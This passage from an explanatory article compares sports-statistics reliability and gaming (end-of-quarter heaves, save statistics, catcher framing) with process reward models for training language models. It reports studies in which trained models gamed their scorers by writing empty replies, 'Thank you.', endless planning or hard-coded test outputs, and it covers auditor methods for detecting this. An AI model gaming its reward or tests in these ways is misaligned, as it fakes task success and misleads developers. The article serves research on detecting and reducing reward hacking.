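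Shrinking each season's estimate toward the player's career average makes the estimates more stable, but some of that gain arises simply because they all share the same average. An analyst who reported only the career average would get perfect stability and would never notice a player's decline. The better argument for shrinkage is that it usually brings the estimates closer to the truth on average, although it biases each one.

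Many of the statistics overlapped. A single combined score for each group captured about three-quarters of the variation in five measures of overall performance (win shares, value over replacement player, player efficiency rating, box plus-minus and points), but only about half of the variation in five defensive statistics. Steals were among the most distinctive basketball statistics, since the other 69 explained just 60% of their variation. In hockey, the other 39 statistics explained only 27% of the variation in takeaways.

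Hockey's plus-minus discriminated poorly between players because teams score so few goals. Measures based on attempted shots did better, and those that included blocked shots had higher discrimination and stability than those that didn't.

### Crediting the past and choosing for the future

Whether luck counts as noise depends on the decision. Franks and colleagues distinguish attribution, such as choosing the season's most valuable player, from acquisition, such as deciding whom to sign. For an award, it doesn't matter whether the player could do it again. His lucky shots won real games, and so did the ones his team-mates set up. A club that signs him is paying for next season, when the luck will be different and so will the team-mates. In the invented example, all 12 units of variance within a season matter for the award, but only the player variance of 6 helps the club. (Clutch hitting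 in baseball is a similar case.)

Language model developers make both kinds of decision. Someone investigating why an agent failed to repair a program wants to know which step ruined that attempt, and the answer needn't apply to any other. Training is closer to signing a player, because rewarding a step makes similar steps more likely in future attempts. If a model guesses a factor and happens to be right, the guess deserves credit for that answer, but reinforcing it may teach the model to guess. Averaging over many attempts removes some of this luck, which helps because the policy can usefully learn only the part of the credit that would recur.

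### Pitchers and balls in play

Baseball analysts long argued about how much of a pitcher's record would repeat from one season to the next. The result of a ball hit into the field depends partly on the fielders. In a 2001 article for Baseball Prospectus, Voros McCracken argued that the number of hits a pitcher allows is a poor measure of how good he is. As Tippett (2003) explains in *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play?*, McCracken separated walks, strikeouts, home runs and hit batsmen, which the pitcher controls directly, from hits on balls in play. He first claimed that pitchers have no control over whether such balls become hits. According to a later Baseball Prospectus article, he softened this after more work, claiming only that major-league pitchers differ much less than people believe.

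Year-to-year correlations support the softer claim. FanGraphs' *Reliever Pitching Metric Correlations, Year-to-Year* reports them separately for starting pitchers and relievers. The last column shows the correlation relievers would have if they differed from starters only in pitching a third as many innings, and if everything that didn't repeat for starters were luck.

| Statistic | Starters | Relievers | Relievers, predicted from innings alone |
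|---|---|---|---|
| Strikeout rate | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Home runs per nine innings | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Earned run average | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Win probability added | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Batting average on balls in play | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The prediction is rough but close enough to suggest that relievers look less consistent mainly because they pitch less. SABR's *What Hitting Metrics Correlate Year-to-Year?* treats a statistic with a low correlation, such as earned run average, as more descriptive than predictive.

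A low correlation doesn't prove that pitchers have no influence over balls in play. FanGraphs' *Basic Pitching Metric Correlation 1955-2012, 2002-2012* points out that pitchers may differ less from each other than hitters do. If every pitcher were equally good at preventing hits, the correlation would be zero however much the skill mattered.

Discrimination therefore depends on the group being compared. Franks and colleagues note that blocks and rebounds separate players well across the whole league but less well among centres, who all get plenty of them. A club choosing between two centres should recalculate the measures for centres alone. Similarly, if a PRM for an online-shopping agent always rates searches above purchases, its scores may discriminate well over all steps even though they don't separate good purchases from bad ones.

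### Repeating the scorer instead of the season

Low stability can also reflect real changes in a player. Mendes-Neves and colleagues followed the Spanish league for ten seasons and found that players typically peaked between 25 and 27 years old. Lionel Messi created less of his value by dribbling and more by passing as Barcelona's older playmakers left.

A policy in training changes much faster, and is supposed to. A step that leaves an early checkpoint with a 30% chance of success may leave a later one with 80%. A scorer that gave both the same value would look perfectly stable and would be wrong at least once. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the two sources of error:

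$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \big[r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)\big] + \big[q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)\big]$$

Here $r(c)$ is the PRM's score for a partial answer $c$, and $q^{\pi}(c)$ is policy $\pi$'s true chance of success from there. Policy $\pi_1$ produced the PRM's training labels, and $\pi_2$ is the policy in use. If the PRM assigns a score of 0.35 to the step above, its total error for the later checkpoint is −0.45, with +0.05 from the scorer and −0.50 from the change of policy. Comparing scores across checkpoints mixes these two sources of error.

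The equivalent of a second season should therefore be a second scorer, rating the same steps by the same frozen policy. The following design is a proposal by analogy with sports, and no published study seems to have carried it out in full for PRMs:

1. Save 2,000 steps from one frozen policy's answers to 200 questions.
2. Train nine PRMs, combining three random seeds (which set the starting weights and the order of the examples) with three resampled sets of training questions.
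3. Write six versions of each question that mean the same thing, and have every PRM score every step under every version.
4. Split the variance of the 108,000 scores into a part that belongs to the step, a part for each scorer's general generosity, and a part for disagreement about particular steps.

Each step corresponds to a player, and each combination of seed, data and wording corresponds to a season. Stability is then the share of the repeatable variation in scores that comes from differences between steps. Developers could find what to fix by measuring how much of the disagreement comes from seed, data and wording separately. A PRM's tendency to score all steps high matters if they compare scores with a fixed threshold, but it cancels if they reward the difference between two scores from the same PRM.

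*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) already varied the training of outcome reward models. It built an ensemble in which each model started with a different random final layer and trained on a random half of the data.

Discrimination needs more care, because the source of chance depends on the kind of score:

| Score | How to measure chance |
|---|---|
| Rollout estimate for one step | Run fresh rollouts |
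| Rating by a language model that samples its answer | Ask again with the same wording |
| Average credit for a kind of step, such as a search | Resample the questions |
| An ordinary trained PRM's score for one step | Nothing to repeat, since the same text gives the same score apart from rounding |

An ordinary PRM therefore automatically has a discrimination near 1 on single steps, so a high value is not evidence that the PRM is good. The measure is informative for rollouts. Suppose the true credits of steps have a standard deviation of 0.10, which is a variance of 0.010. With 16 rollouts at each point and a chance of success near 0.5, chance adds a variance of 0.031, so discrimination is only 0.24. With 64 rollouts at each point, it rises to 0.56.

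Shrinkage suits these estimates as well as it suits three-point percentages. The PRM that Li and colleagues train on success counts uses a beta distribution, as the basketball model does. The distribution's concentration corresponds to $r$, except that the PRM predicts a value for each step instead of estimating one for each player.

### Why asking again isn't enough

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends much the same design for language models that grade answers. The answers and checklist stay fixed while the scoring instruction is paraphrased, since repeating the same wording measures only sampling randomness.

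Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how large the difference can be. The example uses simulated scores for 120 short written requests, so it illustrates the method and doesn't describe real models. Three models score each request five times under each of four wordings, which makes 7,200 scores. When one model repeats its ratings with one wording, the agreement is about 0.93. The generalizability coefficient, which also counts disagreement between wordings and models as error, is much lower for a single score:

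| Wordings × models × runs | Scores per answer | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Four scores spread over two wordings and two models are more useful than five repeats of one set-up. Kishore's variances can also be converted into the sports measures, which gives a single set-up a discrimination of 0.93 and, when the wording and the model change, a stability of 0.72. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, because three or four give very imprecise estimates of how much wording matters.

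Published measurements cover parts of the design, mostly for language models acting as judges and for reward models that score whole answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, now dated OpenAI models rate the same answers 50 times. About 55% of the variance in their scores lay between questions and 45% was noise, a discrimination of roughly 0.55. The answers were nearly all good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges had little to distinguish. When asked to choose the better of two answers, the judges departed from their usual verdict 13.6% of the time. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, although that test used only ten questions.

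Scores can vary as much with the choice of judge as with the task. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the variance between judges was 0.427 for a Claude model's answers, slightly more than the 0.393 between test scenarios. For a Qwen model's answers, the variance between scenarios was larger, at 1.530 compared with 0.947 between judges.

Rewording a prompt can also stretch or squeeze a judge's scale, which a simple split of the variance would miss. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) allows for this by giving each version of a prompt (the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and a paraphrase) its own cut-offs and sharpness, while keeping the underlying quality of each answer the same across versions.

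Trained reward models are sensitive to wording too. *reWordBench* (2025) found that changes that should not affect how two answers rank sometimes lowered the accuracy of leading reward models to well below chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult set of conversations.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, varied the training run by training ten scoring layers on the same preference data, on top of one shared, frozen language model. The ten scores for a single answer had an average variance above 4. The gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one also varied, so the difference wasn't just that some scorers rated every answer higher. Reward scores have no natural unit, so we can't tell how stable the scores are from a variance of 4 without also knowing the variance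 between answers. Scores from ten fully separate models would probably differ more.

The disagreement was useful in training. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small policies in the ordinary way and 80 with a method that changes the policy less where the scorers disagree. On a larger reward model, 29% of the ordinary policies scored below the starting model, compared with 5% of the others. The average reward was about the same for both groups, so the method lowered the risk of harm but didn't improve the typical result.

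The pretraining seed also matters. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which shares an author, Alex D'Amour, with the sports study, found that reward models agreed much less when their base models came from different pretraining runs than when only the reward-training seed differed. The three seeds in the proposed design would not capture this variation, so a developer who can afford it should include more than one base model.

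The closest measurement for PRMs is in *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026). They changed how the reasoning was presented, without changing whether the answer was correct, and rescored the answers with five PRMs. Scores shifted in all five, and the most damaging change varied by PRM. This tests how a fixed scorer reacts to altered steps, so it doesn't show how much a retrained scorer would disagree about the original steps.

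### When several scorers agree

A PRM is independent to the extent that other PRMs' scores can't predict its own. The predictors should also include the outcome reward, since a PRM that mostly repeats it adds little. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that developers who judge PRMs only by how well they pick the best of several answers end up favouring models that check the result more than the process.

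High independence isn't always good, however. A PRM that gave random scores would be completely independent of every other. Two PRMs may also disagree because they learned from the two kinds of label that Liu and colleagues distinguish, one for a step's correctness and one for its expected contribution. PRMs that share a target should agree about the steps and make unrelated mistakes, so the useful quantity is the correlation between their errors, $\rho$. If every pair of $n$ scorers has the same correlation, the panel is worth

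$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent scorers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten language model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ten judges correlated at 0.375 would be worth only 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar shortage for nine judges and finds hardly any benefit from adding more than five.

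Shared errors also inflate stability in the repeat-scorer design. If all nine PRMs make the same mistake about a step, the design counts that mistake as part of the step's own variance.

### The postcode objection

Franks and colleagues point out that a statistic could be perfect by their three measures and still be useless for judging a player. Their example is the postcode of an athlete's birthplace, which never changes, differs between most players, and can't be predicted from any other statistic. They suggest adding a fourth test, relevance, which is whether a statistic has anything to do with winning or whatever else the club cares about. Their hockey results need this test too, because the shot measures that leave out blocked shots were less reliable but might still predict a team's results better.

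A PRM could earn perfect stability in the same way by scoring each step according to its position in the answer. A preference for length is a more realistic danger. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated model scores but not into the human ones. The combined model score still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual tests of agreement. The preference even increased the apparent signal, because all three models shared it. Only a direct comparison exposed it, by showing that the models' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human scores did for each standard deviation of extra length.

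## What happens when players and models are rewarded for the score?

A basketball player who gets the ball near his own basket with two seconds left in a quarter may as well shoot at the far basket. In 2024–25, players took 640 of these long shots, known as heaves, at the ends of the first three quarters and made 25, according to CBS Sports' *NBA to count missed end-of-quarter heaves as team field goals* (2025). Each successful heave was worth three points, so an attempt gained the team about 0.12 points on average, and a miss did no harm because the quarter was over. Occasionally one matters a lot. According to Bleacher Report, Andre Drummond once made a heave that gave Detroit a three-point lead at half-time in a game it won by three.

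A missed heave did lower the player's shooting percentage. If he had made 160 of his 400 three-point shots, one more miss would lower it from 40.0 to 39.9. Even a drop that small can matter, because many players negotiate bonuses tied to their statistics, according to the Denver sports site DNVR. So players learned to hold the ball. They usually took a dribble, then hesitated just long enough for the buzzer to sound before the shot, according to NBC Sports' *NBA will no longer count end-of-quarter heaves as a shot attempt*. Some players shot anyway, including Nikola Jokić, who took a league-high 22 heaves in 2024–25, according to Yardbarker's *New NBA 'heave' rule rewards stars who don't pad stats* (2025).

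Holding the ball is an example of gaming, which means raising a score without improving the result that the score is meant to track. For the 2025–26 season, the NBA tried to stop it by charging the miss to the team and not to the player. The league's terms, as CBS Sports and Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages* give them, are:

- The player shoots in the last three seconds of the first, second or third quarter.
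- He shoots from at least about 36 feet away, which is level with the edge of the centre circle nearer the basket he is aiming at.
- The play began in the backcourt, the half of the court with his own team's basket.

A heave that goes in still counts for the player.

James Kemper and Noah Liptack studied eleven seasons of play-by-play records and found that players took the shot on 58% of their opportunities before the rule and 94% afterwards (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637*, 2026). Before the rule, the most reluctant were efficient shooters and players in the last year of a contract, who had the most to lose from a lower percentage. The fourth quarter, where a miss still counts against the shooter, served as a comparison, so a general trend toward long shots probably doesn't explain the rise.

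The number of attempted heaves also rose, from 151 through November 2024 to 294 through November 2025, according to NBA figures reported by DNVR. The rise from 58% to 94% would not produce an increase that large by itself, so players may now be hurrying to create chances that they used to let expire.

The teams had little at stake. If the 640 heaves were 58% of the opportunities, players passed up about 460 others, worth roughly 54 points across all 30 teams over a whole season. A statistic can evidently distort behaviour even when nobody gains much as a result. As a small side effect, the new rule may encourage players to shoot too early when they have time to dribble closer, because a miss from 37 feet no longer counts against them but a miss from 34 feet still does.

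### Easy saves

Players avoided heaves because the statistic penalized a useful action. A statistic can also reward an easy action that is not very useful. In baseball, a relief pitcher earns a save for finishing a win under certain conditions, and the most familiar way is to pitch the last inning with a lead of one to three runs. A team that takes a three-run lead into the ninth inning nearly always wins, whoever pitches. A tied ninth inning has much higher leverage, but a pitcher who enters then and keeps the game tied gets no save.

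Managers nevertheless came to reserve their best reliever, the closer, for save situations. In a 2016 playoff game in Toronto, the Baltimore Orioles lost in the 11th inning without using Zach Britton, who had converted all 47 of his save chances that season. His manager was waiting for a lead to protect. The statistic's influence is harder to prove here than with heaves. Managers may also believe that pitchers do better in fixed roles, and a visiting team that takes the lead in extra innings still has to defend it.

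Language models also collect easy credit, as Fan and colleagues' household agent did by looking around under a hand-written rule.

### Swaying the judge

Other statistics depend on someone's opinion. A basketball player earns an assist when his pass leads to a basket, and a scorekeeper decides whether the pass led to the basket or just came before it. *Home Sweet Home* (2019) finds that college basketball teams have a home advantage of 15.1% in assists and 18.8% in blocked shots, the two categories in which scorekeepers have the most discretion. The advantage in the other statistics ranges from 0.9% to 7.9%, with shot attempts, which leave little to interpret, near the bottom. If better play explained the whole home advantage, the gap between the two groups would probably be smaller.

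NBA scorekeepers don't all favour the same side. *Adjusting for Scorekeeper Bias in NBA Box Scores* (2016) estimates that Utah's scorekeeper was more likely to award assists to visiting teams than to Utah, and that Dallas's favoured visitors in blocks. The paper's team-level model can't separate a scorekeeper's generosity from a team's better passing at home, so the researchers added data on player and ball locations. Whichever side a scorekeeper favours, a player can gain from the bias without doing anything to influence it.

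Baseball catchers do try to influence the judge. When a batter doesn't swing, an umpire decides whether the pitch crossed the strike zone, and a skilled catcher can receive a pitch just outside the zone so that it looks like a strike. Analysts call this framing. TSN (2026) reports that the 30 best framers of 2025 gained an average of 0.704 runs per 100 innings, or about seven runs over 1,000 innings. Framing exploits the umpire, but unlike holding a basketball, it also improves the team's chance of winning, because the mistaken call counts as a real strike.

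In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting batters, pitchers and catchers ask an automated system to check ball-strike calls. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, according to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) lists 4,452 challenges from part of the season, of which 53.3% succeeded. Catchers won 59.4% of their challenges and batters won 47.4%.

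Early reports suggest that framing has lost some of its value but not most of it. Sports Illustrated's Tom Verducci judged that challenges slightly diminish its effect. The price of a failed challenge helps explain why. By the formula in Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, a player should challenge only if his confidence that the call was wrong is at least

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + v}$$

where $v$ is the number of runs at stake and 0.2 is the assumed cost of losing a challenge. For a call worth 0.3 runs, 40% confidence is enough. For a call worth 0.1 runs, the batter should be 67% sure, so many small thefts will go unchallenged.

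The site also scores framing separately from challenges. It bases framing on the umpire's original call and counts any reversal as "challenge skill", so a catcher who gets a strike called on a pitch outside the zone keeps his framing credit even if the call is overturned. Each figure is misleading without the other. Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* (2026) reported that Cincinnati's Tyler Stephenson had won 32 of his 42 challenges as a catcher, yet his framing had lost his team 27 runs since 2022. A poor framer probably wins more challenges because umpires call many of his true strikes as balls, which gives him more wrong calls to correct.

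### Training on step scores alone

A PRM is also a judge, and a policy in training gets many more attempts to influence it than a catcher gets with an umpire. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME. They used GRPO but replaced the check of the final answer with a PRM's score. These are the results with two different PRMs:

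| PRM | Reward for an answer | How the reward changed | Accuracy | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Score of the last step | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | Elaborate but wrong reasoning |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Lowest score of any step | To 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

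The paper's summary gives rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but its detailed results put only the Qwen run clearly above 0.9.

To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on, and kept the mathematics the same. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because wrong mathematics that a PRM scores highly can still score highly when reworded.

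This problem was hard to detect in ordinary answers. When the researchers reworded answers that no policy had optimised, a larger Skywork PRM's scores fell by only 0.02 on average. The two tests used PRMs of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference. But training also selects wording that the PRM overrates, and ordinary answers may contain very little of it. In separate tests, optimised strings of tokens also raised some PRMs' scores for flawed answers.

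The training results come from a very small model on very hard problems. Tiwari and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy before training, and say only that it stayed near zero in the Skywork run. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one right answer. A model that almost never solves a problem produces few correct solutions for a PRM to reinforce, and the easiest way to raise its score is to write wrong answers that the PRM rates more highly.

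The experiment shows that these PRMs can give high scores to worthless answers and that a model can quickly learn to write such answers through ordinary training. It is weak evidence about what would happen to a model that could already solve many of the problems. Rewarding only correct final answers would probably have taught this model very little too, but it wouldn't have rewarded the model for writing one empty sentence.

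### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies more capable models on easier problems and argues that the main trouble is how training combines a PRM's scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, so high scores for easy steps can make up for a mistake. This is how the wrong notebook answer received a higher total than the right one by restating "9 packs". If the reward were the lowest step score instead, the wrong answer would receive 0 and the right one 0.85.

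Their method, PURE, uses *min-form* credit. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring step of an answer, the credit for step $t$ before subtracting a baseline is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$. Everything up to the worst step shares that step's score, because it led there, and later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE approximates this rule by shrinking every score except the lowest ones and then adding up the results as usual:

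$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The weights work like those in Jia and colleagues' weakest-link average. A smaller $T$ brings the result closer to the true minimum.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step answer from training, in which the model plans for three steps and then makes mistakes in the solution. The last column of the table below applies their formula with $T = 0.1$, the value they used in training, and the other columns follow from their example.

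| Step | Content | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Min-form, $T = 1$ | Min-form, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | Solution, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
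| 7 | Solution, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | Solution, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | Solution, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. The model can raise its score by planning without ever solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Min-form credit is negative for every step, and with $T = 1$ it is most negative for step 5, the first mistake.

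That precision mostly disappears at the training setting, $T = 0.1$, where a good planning step gets the same −0.66 as the first mistake. Min-form credit therefore seems to help mainly by not rewarding high-scoring filler, and only a little by locating the error. It also keeps credit within the range of a single step's score, whereas a sum can grow with the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues expect this limit to make training steadier.

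They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then used it to train three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One set-up rewarded only correct final answers, and another used only the PRM. In a third, the PRM scored every answer but the model also received a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks, with min-form credit wherever training used the PRM:

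| Model | Before training | Final answers only | PRM only | PRM plus a tenth of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

When Cheng and colleagues added up the PRM's scores instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, below the model's starting accuracy of 39.5%. This comparison supports their argument well because only the way of combining the PRM's scores changed. Training with the PRM and min-form credit also matched the accuracy of the final-answer method in about 30% as many steps.

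The sizes of the gains are less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined method's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods' averages are within a percentage point of each other. The other two models had smaller gains, spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

The table also shows each run at its best saved point. This makes the PRM-only runs look better than they should, because they later got worse, and a developer needs known correct answers to tell when to stop training.

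### Near-empty answers

Around step 270, the PRM-only run with min-form credit also began to exploit the PRM. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw exploitation in every experiment that relied only on the PRM, and they call it inevitable in that set-up. A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, credits min-form with suppressing reward hacking, which is accurate for endless planning but overstated for empty replies.

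Taking the lowest score actually encourages short answers, because

$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_n, r_{n+1}) \le \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

When an answer's reward is its lowest step score, an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it. Suppose each step of a sound solution has a 95% chance of getting a high score from an imperfect PRM, independently of the others. All the steps of a ten-step solution then score high only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), while a single harmless sentence nearly always scores high. A model can protect its lowest score by not writing more steps, just as a player could protect a shooting percentage by holding the ball.

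The Qwen run in *Reward Under Attack* fits this account. Its PRM scored steps on whether they were wrong, and a promise to solve the problem isn't wrong. Tiwari and colleagues also found that deleting the question lowered this PRM's scores by only 0.07 on average, so the scores depended little on whether an answer addressed the problem. Cheng and colleagues point to another weakness in their own PRM. It scores each step before processing the next, so its score for "Thank you" can't reflect that nothing follows.

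Tiwari and colleagues used a different PRM and didn't test PURE's division of credit between steps. They gave the lowest step score to the whole answer and let GRPO spread it over every token. Still, both experiments used the minimum and ended with models writing almost no text, which suggests that the minimum does little to stop a model from leaving things out. The collapse probably came sooner in the Qwen run because the small model produced so few correct solutions that could earn a high score.

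Models can exploit even the definition of a step. In one version of PURE, the baseline penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole answer into a single step. The PRM then produced only one score per answer, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps.

### Four remedies

Sports leagues and developers have tried several ways to stop gaming, and the quality of the evidence varies:

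| Remedy | Evidence from sport | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Charge someone else for the failure | Strong, from the heave rule | Some, from systems with several agents |
| Change what counts | Little, and partly discouraging | Good for delaying exploitation |
| Judge better | Early and partial, from baseball's challenges | Good, but from scorers of whole answers |
| Keep the final result in the reward | No direct test | Good on problems that the model can often solve |

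Assigning a penalty to someone else works when the penalty is unfair and discourages a useful action. The NBA could identify the action with three short conditions, and it made sense to record the miss against the team. Feng and colleagues' separate baselines did something similar for their search agent, which the system stopped calling when all the agents shared a baseline. This remedy doesn't address undeserved credit, because a catcher who steals strikes or a model that writes impressive nonsense isn't trying to escape a penalty.

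To change behavior, a new measure has to replace the one that people or models are rewarded for. According to NBC Sports, the statistics site Cleaning the Glass left heaves out of its shooting figures before the NBA acted. Players kept holding the ball, presumably because the official percentage still mattered to them. In training, the developer controls the measure completely, so a change takes effect at once, as it did when Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. That change delayed exploitation from training step 25 to step 270, but the model then found a different shortcut.

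Better judging attacks the problem more directly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other. A "hacker" looks for answers that a fixed reward model overrates, while an "auditor" reads the reward model's internal activity and learns to recognise them. The auditor then helps to train a new policy by reducing the reward for suspicious answers:

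$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ controls how severely the reward is reduced. Baseball's automated system is also a second judge, but teams can consult it only a few times a game, whereas the auditor checks every answer.

On programming tasks, a model can cheat by hard-coding the outputs that the visible tests expect. For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that did this from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the auditor, the share was 18.4%, and the model passed slightly more hidden tests (38.4% against 37.1%). Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers instead left the share at 32.3%. The auditor therefore removed most of the extra cheating, but the model still cheated almost five times as often as before training. GPT-4 classified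 which answers were cheating, so the figures depend on its accuracy.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) corrects a reward model without retraining it. The method compares good answers with flawed ones that the model prefers, finds the directions in the model's internal activity that separate the two, and removes those directions from its final calculation. Across eight reward models, this raised the rate of correct rankings on the targeted flaws by 21.1 percentage points. The test used fixed answers, though, and Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model that handles fixed answers well may still fail once a policy is trained to maximize its scores.

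The safeguard with the best evidence in step-by-step training is keeping the final result in the reward. Cheng and colleagues' main combined run stayed stable even though only a tenth of the problems came with correct answers to check against. But when they doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in another run, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the model had begun to write long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly, and the answer checker accepted them. Marking such answers wrong didn't help much, because the model then repeated itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

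Rewarding the final result also seems to give little protection against empty replies on very hard problems, where developers most want help from step scores. Suppose the reward is the PRM's score plus 1 for a correct answer. An empty reply then earns more reward on average than a real attempt if it raises the PRM's score by more than it lowers the chance of being correct. If the model solves a problem 70% of the time, an empty reply must raise the PRM's score by more than 0.70. If the model solves it 3% of the time, a rise of 0.04 is enough. Checking the answers to only a tenth of the problems should weaken the protection further. Cheng and colleagues' run was therefore more stable than this calculation would predict, and checking a tenth may not be enough with a different PRM.

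## How can one test whether the credit is right and whether it helps?

A developer who says a PRM works may mean that its scores predict results, that they measure what each action caused, or that training on them produces a better policy. Each claim can be true without the other two, as the table shows with three invented ways to score the turns of an agent that repairs software.

| Score | Does it predict success? | Does it measure what the turn caused? | Does training on it help? |
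|---|---|---|---|
| High for writing a closing summary, which the agent does only after its tests pass | Yes | No, because the repair was already finished | No, because the agent learns to write summaries sooner |
| The exact effect of running the tests instead of skipping them, +0.02 | Hardly, because success depends mostly on the bug | Yes | No, because the agent already runs them every time |
| A fixed bonus for opening an unread file | No, because the agent opens more files when it is struggling | No, because useful and useless files earn the same | Yes, if the agent used to get stuck in one file |

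Basketball research has the same gaps. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (Zhou and Guan, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a result, estimating what an action would change, and checking whether a decision rule improved results once a team used it. Zhou and Guan find the research strongest at measuring and predicting, and weaker at comparing the actions a team could take.

### Calibration

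Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. When a model gives teams a 70% chance of winning, they should win about 70% of the time. To check this, an analyst groups the forecasts into probability bands and compares the average forecast in each band with the share of wins. If a PRM scores 1,000 partial answers at about 0.8 and only 600 of them lead to a correct final answer, it is overconfident by about 0.2 in that band.

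Calibration matters for credit because credit is the difference between two probabilities. Decroos and colleagues give this as a reason for judging VAEP by its Brier score. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, but the scorer always outputs a value halfway between the true probability and 0.5. It outputs 0.45 and 0.65, so the step gets a credit of 0.2 instead of 0.4, even though the scorer ranks every state correctly.

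A test of ranking alone would miss that error. Decroos and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a simpler model than the one they chose. When comparing a state that led to a goal with one that didn't, it gave the first a higher scoring chance 72% of the time, close to the chosen model's 77%. But its Brier score, 0.01601, was hardly better than the score from always predicting the average rate.

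The Brier score can be split to show where a forecast goes wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = E\big[(p-\bar{o}_p)^2\big] - E\big[(\bar{o}_p-\bar{o})^2\big] + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

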